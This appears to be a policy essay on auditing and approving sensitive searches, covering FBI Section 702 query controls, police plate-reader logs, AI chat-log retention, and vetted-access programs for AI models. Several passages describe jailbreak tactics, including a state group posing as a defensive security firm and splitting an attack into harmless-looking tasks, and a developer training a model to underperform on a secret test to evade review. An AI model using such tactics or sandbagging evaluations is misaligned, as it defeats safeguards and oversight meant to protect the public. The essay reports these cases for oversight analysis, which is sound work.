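The analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts suggesting the data contains some, and must word the search so that it doesn't return much else. Suppose agents find an Ohio phone number in a captured terrorist's phone. A search for that number would probably meet the standard, but a search for everyone with the same surname as the number's owner would not. An auditor can tell whether a search met the standard if the analyst has written down the facts behind it.

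### From a sample to every search

Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division used to check these searches by visiting some of the FBI's field offices each year and reviewing about 90 days of activity. They visited some small offices only once every four years, so they never reviewed about 94% of the days on which those offices could have run searches. The *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) describes this system and the one that replaced it. Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, wrote the report, and the board has not voted on it because it lacks enough members.

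Even so, sampling revealed a serious problem. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) recounts that from about 2016 the auditors found more and more improper searches, many by staff who misunderstood the standard. In 2018 the FISA court found that the FBI's practice was inconsistent with the statute and the Fourth Amendment. In 2020 and 2021 the auditors still found improper searches, including some for members of Congress, for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

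Many improper searches were accidents. When analysts searched several FBI databases at once, they also searched the Section 702 data unless they remembered to exclude it. In June and August 2021 the FBI reversed this default, so analysts had to choose to include the data. In June it also began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. A batch lets an analyst run a long list of names with a single justification, so one bad decision can produce thousands of improper searches.

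In March 2022 the FBI began requiring approval for sensitive searches. An analyst needed the deputy director's permission to search for a politician or a journalist, and a lawyer's permission to search for a religious leader.

The FBI took longer to get the written reasons right. From 2019, analysts could choose a ready-made reason from a menu, but the FISA court doubted that these reasons were very informative. From late 2021, analysts had to write their own after running the search but before reading the messages it found. Some staff found ways to read the messages without entering a reason, so in September 2023 the FBI began requiring one before the search. This also guards against the hindsight that worried Stuntz. At the same time, the FBI extended the requirement for a lawyer's approval to batches of any size.

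In April 2024 the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American, except when someone's life or safety was at risk. It also required the Justice Department to audit every such search within 180 days. The FBI decided that only lawyers could approve these searches. The department's auditors begin reviewing each week's searches the following week, and the FBI's auditors review them separately.

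Under penalties that some staff call "FISA jail", analysts who carelessly break the rules lose access to the data until they have had more training. After a third mistake within two years, they can lose access permanently or have to move to another job.

| Period | Searches for Americans | Main new controls |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 3,171,012 | |
| Second half of 2021 | 223,041 | Opt-in default, a lawyer's approval for large batches, reasons in the analyst's own words |
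| 2022 | 119,383 | Approval for sensitive searches |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for careless searches, reasons before the search, a lawyer's approval for all batches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval and audit of every search |
| 2025 | 7,413 | |

The annual figures run from December to November.

### How much of the fall is real

One FBI employee accounts for most of the drop in 2021. Nearly all the searches in the first half of that year came from a few batches the employee ran to find possible American victims of Russian hackers. The year to November 2020, when the FBI ran 852,894 searches, is a fairer baseline, and the total for 2022 was still 86% lower.

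The figures also measure different things. The two half-years add up to about 3.4 million, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General gives 2,964,643 for the full reporting year. The annual figures since 2022 include each search term once, however often staff used it, while the auditors count repeated searches separately. This is one reason the number of searches they reviewed in the first year of the new law, 9,089, exceeds the published total of 5,518 for 2024.

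Several reforms overlapped, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The FISA court saw the new default as the only apparent explanation for the fall in 2021, but PCLOB's staff also point to the approval rule for large batches, which began around the same time. Batches had almost disappeared by the time Congress acted. The FBI approved 153 from March to November 2022 and only two from September 2023 to May 2024, even though the rule by then also covered small batches.

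The total rose by about a third in 2025, which ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, called a slight increase. Some of the growth probably came from criminal trials, in which prosecutors must give defendants certain evidence the government holds. Searches made only to find evidence of a crime rose from 114 to 1,081, although the second figure includes repeats. The FBI also ran about five times as many searches in batches as the year before.

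The fall in searches made it possible to audit all of them. The FBI's own audit unit has only six or seven people. At the 2021 rate, they would have had about 57,000 searches to review each week, but in the first year of the 2024 law they had about 175 a week. The break-even rule assumes that people make the same number of requests under either system, so it leaves out this advantage of prior authorization.

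### What 98.66% compliance covers

In the first year of the 2024 law, 98.66% of the FBI's searches for Americans followed the rules, according to PCLOB. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General puts the figure at 98.6% and reports that 68 of the 127 searches that broke the rules didn't meet the standard: 37 contained a typing error, 13 left out a limit such as the type of case, and 18 had too little factual basis. Most of the others lacked the right approval. In 2021, about 9.4% of the searches that auditors checked didn't meet the standard, though that figure comes from a sample of offices.

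All these results depend on the judgment of the National Security Division. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General didn't examine individual searches, and PCLOB's staff took their compliance rate from the Inspector General's report. A later government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, gives a rate of 98.9%, but only for searches that the FBI had identified as concerning Americans.

That last condition matters because analysts label their own searches. The auditors also sampled 10,667 searches that analysts had labelled as not concerning Americans, and found that 64 did concern Americans, most of them without approval. The sample covered 18 of the FBI's more than 50 field offices and one headquarters division, for two or three months each. If those offices were typical, analysts would mislabel several hundred searches for Americans a year, more than the 127 faulty searches that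 the full audit found.

The approvers all work for the FBI, so they aren't independent in the sense of *Prokuratuur*. Paul Abbate, the deputy director until January 2025, told investigators he had turned down several sensitive requests. But the FBI keeps no record of refused requests, so outsiders can't tell how strict the approvers are. The Justice Department's auditors work outside the FBI, but the FBI is part of their department, and they also represent the government before the FISA court.

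Congress had already required the FBI, from 2018, to get an order from the FISA court before reading the results of certain searches for evidence of a crime. By September 2023 the FBI had never asked for one, although the government had reported a handful of cases that required it. The rule applied only when an analyst was looking solely for evidence of a crime, in a criminal investigation unrelated to national security, so whether a judge saw the case depended on how analysts described their own purpose. In 2021 the FISA court said that a report of no such searches for Americans in three months "strains credulity". The 2024 law banned most of these searches.

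### Searches that staff no longer run

Some FBI and Justice Department officials worry that analysts now skip searches they ought to run. They gave the DOJ Office of the Inspector General several possible reasons, including the paperwork, questions from two sets of auditors, and fear of punishment for an honest mistake. Many searches return nothing, so an analyst may also decide that a search isn't worth the effort. But none of the interviewees who run searches said they held back themselves; they had only heard that colleagues did.

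Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has studied the question systematically. The Kentucky research on opioids suggests that the officials may be partly right, because doctors there prescribed less even to patients whose records contained nothing alarming. The FBI could test this by sampling closed cases in which nobody searched for an American and asking a separate team to run the searches that the facts would have justified. The team could count how often a search would have helped. Each test search would also need approval, since it would intrude on someone's privacy.

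According to PCLOB, the Justice Department has also heard that some staff read through the data by hand to avoid running a search. This is slow, and it leaves no record of which American they were looking for.

### The filter that the log missed

Since 2014, the FBI's main system for this data had included a filter. After searching for a foreign target's messages, an analyst could choose someone from a list of people who had communicated with the target and see only that person's messages. The FBI didn't consider this a new search, so the software didn't require a reason or an approval and kept no record of the choice, even when the person was an American.

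Justice Department lawyers noticed the filter in August 2024 during a visit to a field office. They have no access to the system, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it. They couldn't have found the problem in the log, because it didn't record uses of the filter. In February 2025 they concluded that each use was a separate search. The FBI switched the filter off, rebuilt it to record each use and prompt staff to answer the usual questions, and switched it back on later that year.

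PCLOB's staff think the risk to privacy was probably minimal. Except in rare cases, the filter displayed only messages the first search had already found. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, gives a similarly mild account, in which the department simply changed its mind about what counts as a search.

The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, is much more critical in *FISA Section 702* (2026). It argues that the published number of searches for 2024 is incomplete and that the true number is probably unknowable. It also says the high compliance rate can't be taken at face value, because nobody audited the searches that people made with the filter.

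PCLOB's staff are right that the filter rarely gave analysts new messages, but it made singling out an American easier. Suppose a foreign target has exchanged 5,000 messages with 200 people. An analyst who would never read all 5,000 could use the filter to read the 30 that involve one American. The reason on file would explain the FBI's interest in the foreigner, but not in the American. Approval for searches about Americans exists to prevent this kind of unexplained attention, even within data the FBI already holds.

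The Brennan Center also has the better argument about the statistics, because nobody knows whether analysts used the filter on Americans 50 times or 50,000. Abuse may still have been rare. The Justice Department estimated that most of these searches would have met the standard if the original search had. It also found no sign that anyone had used the filter to look for politicians or journalists, though it had little chance of finding one without records.

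A similar problem came up in March 2026, when the FISA court renewed the program for another year. The American Prospect (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the court told the agencies to rebuild their filters to follow the rules for searches about Americans. The Brennan Center, also relying on press reports, says the FBI had been using a second filter, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the National Security Agency and the CIA had similar ones. If so, the figures for 2025 are incomplete too. The court's opinion is still secret, so outsiders can't check how widely staff used these filters.

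### Should a judge approve these searches?

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to pass even a temporary extension, as the Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported. The agencies are still collecting messages. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain in force until they expire, and the March order expires on 17 March 2027. The Justice Department's duty to audit every search was set to end earlier, by 20 April 2026 at the latest, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General had recommended that the department's lawyers continue the audits.

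Congress is divided over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search Section 702 data for an American's communications. One bill would renew Section 702 unchanged, and another would add a warrant requirement. The House rejected a similar requirement in 2024 in a 212-212 tie. Supporters gained a new argument when a court in New York ruled that searching the stored data is a separate search under the Fourth Amendment (Nextgov/FCW, *DOJ watchdog to review FBI data retrieval uses under contested spying authority*, 2025). Many senior intelligence officials reply that warrants would slow investigations.

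The workload matters less than it did when the FBI ran millions of searches. The FBI ran 7,413 searches for Americans in 2025, or about 30 each working day. Users of San Jose's number-plate database exceeded that annual total in an average day. Federal magistrates could review 30 requests a day between them, although each would take longer than a quick check by an FBI lawyer.

A warrant also requires probable cause, which some justified searches lack. The employee who ran the huge batches in 2021 was looking for possible victims, whom nobody suspected of anything. The 2024 proposal had exceptions for emergencies and for people who consented to the search, but asking for consent can reveal a secret investigation. A magistrate would see only the facts the FBI chose to include, which was the main weakness of the Carter Page applications.

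Congress had still not settled the matter in early December. The leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. Supporters hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). EFF and more than 25 other groups objected to that plan on 12 November, and negotiators had not decided on it by 18 November.

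### Outsiders read the police logs

Outsiders can't read the FBI's log, but they have read many entries in Flock's. When a police department shares its number-plate cameras with other departments, Flock gives it a log of their searches. Many officers search the whole national network at once, so even a small town's log can contain searches by thousands of agencies. Journalists and campaigners can request these logs under state public-records laws.

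In May 2025 the technology news site 404 Media used logs from Danville, Illinois, to show that local police across the country had run thousands of searches related to immigration enforcement. EFF later studied about 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. It found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches related to protests. A federal inspector would have needed a lot of time and legal authority to examine that many departments.

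In one entry, an officer at a Texas sheriff's office gave "had an abortion, search for female" as the reason for searching more than 83,000 cameras in several states. The sheriff said the woman's family was worried about her safety. Documents that came out months later showed that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the fetus and had asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman. The log entry didn't prove what the deputies were doing, but reporters learned from it which case to look into.

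This kind of audit mostly catches people who write down a bad reason. An officer who searches for a former girlfriend is more likely to type "investigation" or a real case number. To catch that officer, an auditor would have to compare the search with the case file, which outsiders usually can't see. An independent inspector with access to the files could review the stated reasons and also make that comparison, starting with a random sample of searches that look ordinary.

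### The danger of keeping a log

An AI system's log reveals more than a list of number plates, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems. If a provider keeps every question for an auditor, anyone else who obtains the log can read those questions too.

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for using its articles to train AI models. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI normally removes such conversations within 30 days. The newspaper thought that some of them might show people using ChatGPT to read its articles without paying. The order covered the conversations of ordinary users, who were not parties to the case, but not those of large organizations on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan.

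OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended in September 2025, but the company still had to preserve those it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give the newspaper's side a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that decision in January 2026. Even with names removed, someone who describes their job, town and illness may still be easy to recognize.

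Criminal investigators want these records too. In October 2025, *Forbes* reported on what appeared to be the first known warrant for a user's ChatGPT prompts. Federal agents were looking for the person who ran a child-abuse website. The suspect had told an undercover agent about some harmless prompts he had given ChatGPT, and the agents used the warrant to request information from OpenAI about the person who had typed them.

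The agents in that case had a strong reason and were looking for one person. But if a company can find a user from the words of a prompt, police could also ask it to name everyone who asked a certain question. Such a warrant would resemble a geofence warrant, with a question in place of a location. Investigators in Texas could seek the names of people who asked where to get an abortion. People who expect this may stop asking, including some who need the answer.

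Deleting logs quickly reduces these risks but limits what an audit can find. If a provider deletes everything after 30 days, it will have no record of the early questions in request C once a pathogen project has been running for six months. It could instead keep the full text of requests a classifier flags, and only the account, time and general subject of the rest. That would protect most users, but the provider would lose the text of any dangerous request the classifier missed.

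## How access to powerful AI is approved and monitored now

With a few exceptions, Anthropic relaxes its cybersecurity filters only for customers whose exchanges it can store and review. Request A, the tester's request for an exploit, is stored only if it gets past a filter and Anthropic has approved two applications from the tester's firm.

### A classifier blocks the request

If the tester asks one of Anthropic's generally available models for the exploit, a classifier may block the answer. According to Anthropic, anyone may use these models to review code, patch known flaws and look for flaws in their own software. The classifiers are more likely to interrupt someone analysing malware or checking that an exploit works.

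In January 2025, Anthropic's researchers described how they built one set of filters. They wrote rules in plain English about what a model may discuss, had a model produce many examples of permitted and forbidden exchanges, and trained two classifiers on the examples. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. The researchers tested 10,000 jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. The classifiers reduced the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%.

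An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, 16 attempts would give the attacker better than even odds of succeeding at least once. But they would leave 16 entries in the log, so a provider that reads its log might catch the attacker before one succeeds or soon after.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says it suspects that no provider can yet prevent every jailbreak. It therefore tries to make jailbreaks either narrow or hard to find, and monitors use to catch those that work. For this monitoring, it began keeping customers' Fable data for 30 days, a change it admits was unpopular with them.

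### The tester's firm applies

The firm can ask for looser filters through the Cyber Verification Program, which had three tiers in early December 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real | Penetration testing and writing exploits | Attack tests on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
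| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum users | No default limit for an organization | 75 | 25 |
| Who reviews it | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, together with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Request A needs Red Team Access. Anthropic asks an established testing firm for one proof in the firm's own name, such as a recognized accreditation or credit for finding a recent software flaw. A smaller firm can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted document from a recent job. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check on a public register, and usually won't accept a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile. This preference makes forgery harder, but the firm still vouches for its own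 security controls, including background checks on staff.

None of this evidence has to concern the client in request A. In its second application, for client work, the firm describes the service, says who will operate the model and names a company officer who takes responsibility. Anthropic aims to decide on such applications in about a week. The firm's staff must review everything before the client receives it, and the client may not use the model directly.

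An administrator at the firm then gives the tester one of the 75 places. If the firm exceeds its limit, all its users lose the special access until it removes someone. The tester resends the request, and the model now writes the exploit, unless a filter still blocks it by mistake. Some requests remain forbidden in every tier, including help with extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system with traffic) and mass destruction of data.

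### What the approval leaves to the log

If 75 testers each sent 200 requests a day, the firm would send 15,000 a day under one approval, and no one at Anthropic would check which client each request was for.

Later review has to make up for that. Automated systems flag suspicious exchanges, and people review the flags by default. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't support this human review yet, so most Bedrock customers can't join the program. Anthropic evidently considers its approval unsafe without an audit, which is consistent with the break-even example.

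Organizations that are already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity, can use the program without Anthropic keeping their data, but only for internal work. An exempt bank could have a model write exploits against its own systems and leave no record with Anthropic, while the tester's exploit for a client would stay in the log. The bank's requests may well be safer, since it has permission to attack itself, but Anthropic would find it harder to catch a dishonest employee there.

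Anthropic is also preparing to let eligible organizations store the data in cloud systems they control, which would keep sensitive details of their weaknesses out of Anthropic's storage. An auditor would then need some assurance that the organization couldn't delete relevant entries.

### OpenAI's cyber program

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added higher tiers for people who proved more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The program is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products that launched in June, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

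Daybreak Blue covers defensive work, much like Anthropic's lowest tier. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploits, and only organizations can apply for it. OpenAI's access rules also depend on the model. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organization has Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model, requires another approval.

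OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that an outside company, Persona, verifies a business, and OpenAI then reviews whether the business is suitable. OpenAI says individuals who want Blue access must verify their identity, pay for a subscription and sign in with a physical security key. The key makes it harder for a criminal to take over a verified user's account.

After approval, the looser safeguards stay off until an administrator enables them. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, most approved users must also turn them on before making a request. This resembles approval of a single request, except that users turn them on themselves and don't have to give a reason. This step could still help an auditor, because a user who took it can't easily claim to have found an exploit by accident.

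The tester may have more trouble with OpenAI than with Anthropic. OpenAI lets users test systems they don't own if the owner has explicitly authorized the tests. But the onboarding guide limits Daybreak to internal security work and excludes "externally offered security services". A firm that tests clients' systems probably needs to apply to OpenAI's separate partner program.

According to OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the company expects some misuse to get past these checks and also relies on its other safeguards.

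### Vetted access for biology

Approval in Anthropic's cyber program would not help a biologist with request C, the pathogen work, because the program leaves the biology filters unchanged. OpenAI has a separate program for using its general models in biology. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks for proof of the applicant's identity and employer, and for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission.

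The organization may then use the program only for the work it described in its application. This is closer to an end-use condition than anything in the cyber programs, but a purpose such as "vaccine development" could still cover thousands of questions. The contract also calls for a way for staff to report misconduct and a named person to watch for insider threats. Organizations must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse.

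The organization also agrees to cover what OpenAI owes to third parties if someone uses the access in a way that violates the terms. This gives a university a financial reason to supervise its staff, but no university could pay for the damage an epidemic would cause.

OpenAI's most capable biology models belong to a family called GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers, Discovery for everyday scientific work and Research for work at the frontier. Research users need further approval and can use newer models. Discovery users get an older model with its own safeguards, and OpenAI monitors them more strictly. OpenAI is therefore using audit partly as a substitute for approval. This saves vetting costs, but it means lighter monitoring of Research users, who could do the most damage if wrongly approved.

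Some of the people OpenAI approves are trying to make request C less dangerous. On 29 May 2026, the company began sponsoring access to GPT-Rosalind for selected developers of biological defences (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*). One of them, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, is Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. Someone who got a dangerous answer from a model might still have to order DNA, so screening those orders offers another chance to stop them.

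None of these programs covers request B, the police profile, because they check whether a user will pass on dangerous capabilities, not whether an analyst has a good enough reason to look into someone's life.

### The company that sells also approves

In all these programs except Anthropic's top tier, the company that sells the model alone decides who gets fewer restrictions. OpenAI states that a purchase doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak. That rules out openly selling approvals, but OpenAI could still review a big customer's application more leniently.

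Unlike an outside approver, the seller has tested what the model can do and can compare one account's requests with those of millions of other accounts. A magistrate who received request A would have to ask the seller how dangerous the exploit was.

Anthropic considers whether a government could force an applicant to share its access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, even though selling to them can be lucrative. The company would suffer from the scandal if a customer it had approved carried out an attack, which may explain some of its caution.

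But a scandal happens only if someone discovers the misuse and traces it to the model, and the company holds the log that would help them do so. The drug distributors also had reputations to protect, yet they kept filling suspicious orders for years. Fear of scandal can also make a company too strict with small or foreign firms, since few people will hear about it if the company wrongly refuses one. A firm that Anthropic refuses can apply again after seven days, but the program's instructions don't mention an appeal to anyone outside the company.

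The company's knowledge is a good reason to let it screen applications, but not to leave its decisions unchecked, because an outsider could review a sample of approvals and refusals without knowing how to build the model.

### The government steps in

Until 2026, American companies largely decided for themselves when to release a model. In April, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws that criminals could exploit. PBS reported that President Trump planned to sign an order on AI security in May but cancelled, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead.

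The US president signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under that framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and would work with the government to choose those partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory licence.

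Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a mandatory export control directive to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

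On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported roughly 20 approved customers. The same day, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer of its two models, stayed offline.

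The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026), and the company began restoring access the next day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

These decisions concerned models and customers. Once a company was on the list for GPT-5.6, no official reviewed what its staff asked.

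### The security case

The administration could cite Anthropic's own warning. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks thought there was some truth in the warning.

If a model can find flaws in a hospital's software, a few weeks' head start lets the hospital fix them before criminals can use the same model. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protecting critical infrastructure among the order's aims, and the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says a review window may help agencies discover, before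 a model's release, how it could be abused, and compares the policy with existing oversight of other technologies with both civilian and military uses.

A head start would help much less with request C, since a month isn't enough time to make and distribute a vaccine. The order's test covers only cyber capabilities.

There is also a reason to keep parts of the test secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to do badly on them and avoid review. That risk doesn't explain why the government would hide its deadlines or its rules for choosing customers.

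The case for the June shutdown is harder to assess because the government hasn't published its evidence. Anthropic says officials described a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It also says other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable, also said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the shutdown had a factual basis. Restoring the more powerful Mythos before Fable doesn't help the government's case either, although only selected users got access to Mythos.

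### A licence without published criteria

Critics across the political spectrum say that the United States now licenses AI models without admitting it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary program was in practice mandatory preapproval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion and treats the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI could presumably have refused to limit GPT-5.6, but two weeks earlier the government had forced its chief rival's best models offline.

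The legal basis is also unclear. Just Security points out that the administration could not have created a compulsory licence through the order alone, because the order doesn't invoke a law that would permit one. In June the government got similar results by applying export controls to one company and making a request to another.

Many of the critics don't oppose review itself. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, and Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order has most of the parts of a good system but should have made them mandatory.

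Critics share the complaint that nobody outside the process can find out the rules. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that about 100 organizations had early access by then, under criteria that remained secret. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a place in the trusted-partner program as one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October and that it was unclear even which models it covered.

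Secret criteria make favouritism hard for outsiders to detect. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which the government gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. The Center has no evidence that this has happened.

De Mooy proposes that the government publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review but keep its test questions classified. Export rules already publish the performance score above which a chip needs a licence. She also wants a fixed time limit on the review, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. That would resemble the protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film-licensing case. A developer that disagreed could appeal to another authority.

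The June shutdown lacked most of these protections. It might be defensible as an emergency measure, since officials who believed attackers had a working jailbreak would have had little time for a hearing. But emergency powers need independent review soon after their use, and the department that ordered the shutdown also decided when to end it, 18 days later. The administration wasn't neutral either, since the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over its attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk".

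### What monitoring has caught

Companies have found serious misuse in their logs. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of important decisions.

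The attackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by telling it that it worked for a real security company doing defensive tests, which is almost the same story as request A. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Today's cyber program would at least ask such a company to prove it exists. A government could set up a front company and wait a year for its registration to become old enough, but that would take planning.

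Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, after some attacks had already succeeded. It investigated for about ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and warning the victims. It published its account in November but didn't say when the first attack began, so outsiders can't calculate the most important delay, between the first misuse and its discovery. At its busiest, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, so an attack could advance a long way in the time a human reviewer needed to read one flagged exchange.

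Another Anthropic report, from August 2025, shows more clearly how slow detection can be. It describes a Chinese hacker who used Claude over a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese targets, including telecommunications companies. A 30-day log would have contained only the last part of that campaign.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked for help editing a report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the account, and the log gave its investigators a rare description of how such operations work.

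These examples show that monitoring can catch capable attackers, but not what share it misses, because companies can report only the misuse they detect and they choose which cases to publish.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence. Human reviewers examined the account and OpenAI banned it. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, about a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company decided not to.

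On 10 February 2026, about eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. It confirmed that it had considered reporting the account in 2025, but said the messages had not met its standard at the time, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It also discovered that the user had opened a second account after the ban.

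In this case, the monitoring worked and people read the flagged messages in time. If there was a failure, it was in deciding what to do next. Banning a user protects OpenAI's service but does little to protect anyone from a person who already has a gun. Similarly, closing the account in request C would not remove a pathogen from a laboratory.

OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for reporting users to the police, and said it would report the same account under the new rules. The change will probably save some lives, but it can also harm people who pose no threat. Many people write violent fiction or describe frightening thoughts to a chatbot, and very few of them attack anyone. If one flagged user in 1,000 were dangerous, reporting them all would send police to 999 others, some of whom might then stop talking to anyone about those thoughts.

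The police could have judged the risk better than OpenAI, because they knew more about the user's life. Officers had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. About two years before the attack, they had taken guns from the home and later returned them to the owner.

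## Rubber-stamping: what a high approval rate shows

Critics have long called the FISA court a rubber stamp because it refuses so few applications. One could make the same argument about any approver that grants nearly everything, reasoning that a real review would refuse noticeably more and that the approver therefore isn't really reviewing anything.

An approver's approval rate is usually easy to find, although it can depend on what officials count. Showing that a real review would refuse more requests is much harder, because most of them may be sound. A detective who expects a judge to turn her down may wait until she has better evidence. The government can drop a weak FISA application after a phone call from the court's staff. Most people who apply to a verified-access program as penetration testers probably do that work.

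Applicants have less reason to screen their own requests when applying is easy. Tech Policy Press' *Electronic Warrants Undermine Our Rights* argues that the time and energy officers once spent getting a warrant discouraged weak applications. Well over half of US states now have systems that let officers apply from anywhere with a phone signal. In Utah, one of these states, electronic applications rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 37 a day in 2019, though police also had more digital evidence to ask for. Software that drafted applications would make applying even easier, and approvers might then see more weak but well-written requests.

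### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are bad. A careful reviewer refuses half of the bad requests and 2% of the good ones. A lazy reviewer reads nothing and refuses 2.5% of requests at random.

| | Careful reviewer | Lazy reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests refused | 50 | 2 or 3 |
| Good requests refused | 198 | About 248 |
| Approval rate | 97.5% | 97.5% |
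| Share of refusals that were right | 20% | 1% |

Nobody could tell these reviewers apart by their approval rates. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests, more than either of them. A reputation for strictness could raise the rate further. If 80 of the 100 people with bad requests didn't submit them because they expected a refusal, the perfect reviewer would refuse only 20 of the remaining 9,920 requests and approve 99.8%.

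An inspector could learn much more from the refusals than from the approvals. A random sample of 50 refusals would include about ten bad requests for the careful reviewer, and probably one or none for the lazy one. A sample of 200 approvals would include about one bad request for the careful reviewer and two for the lazy one, which is too small a difference to prove anything. An organization that wants to check its approvers should therefore keep the requests they refuse.

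### Three minutes for a warrant in Utah

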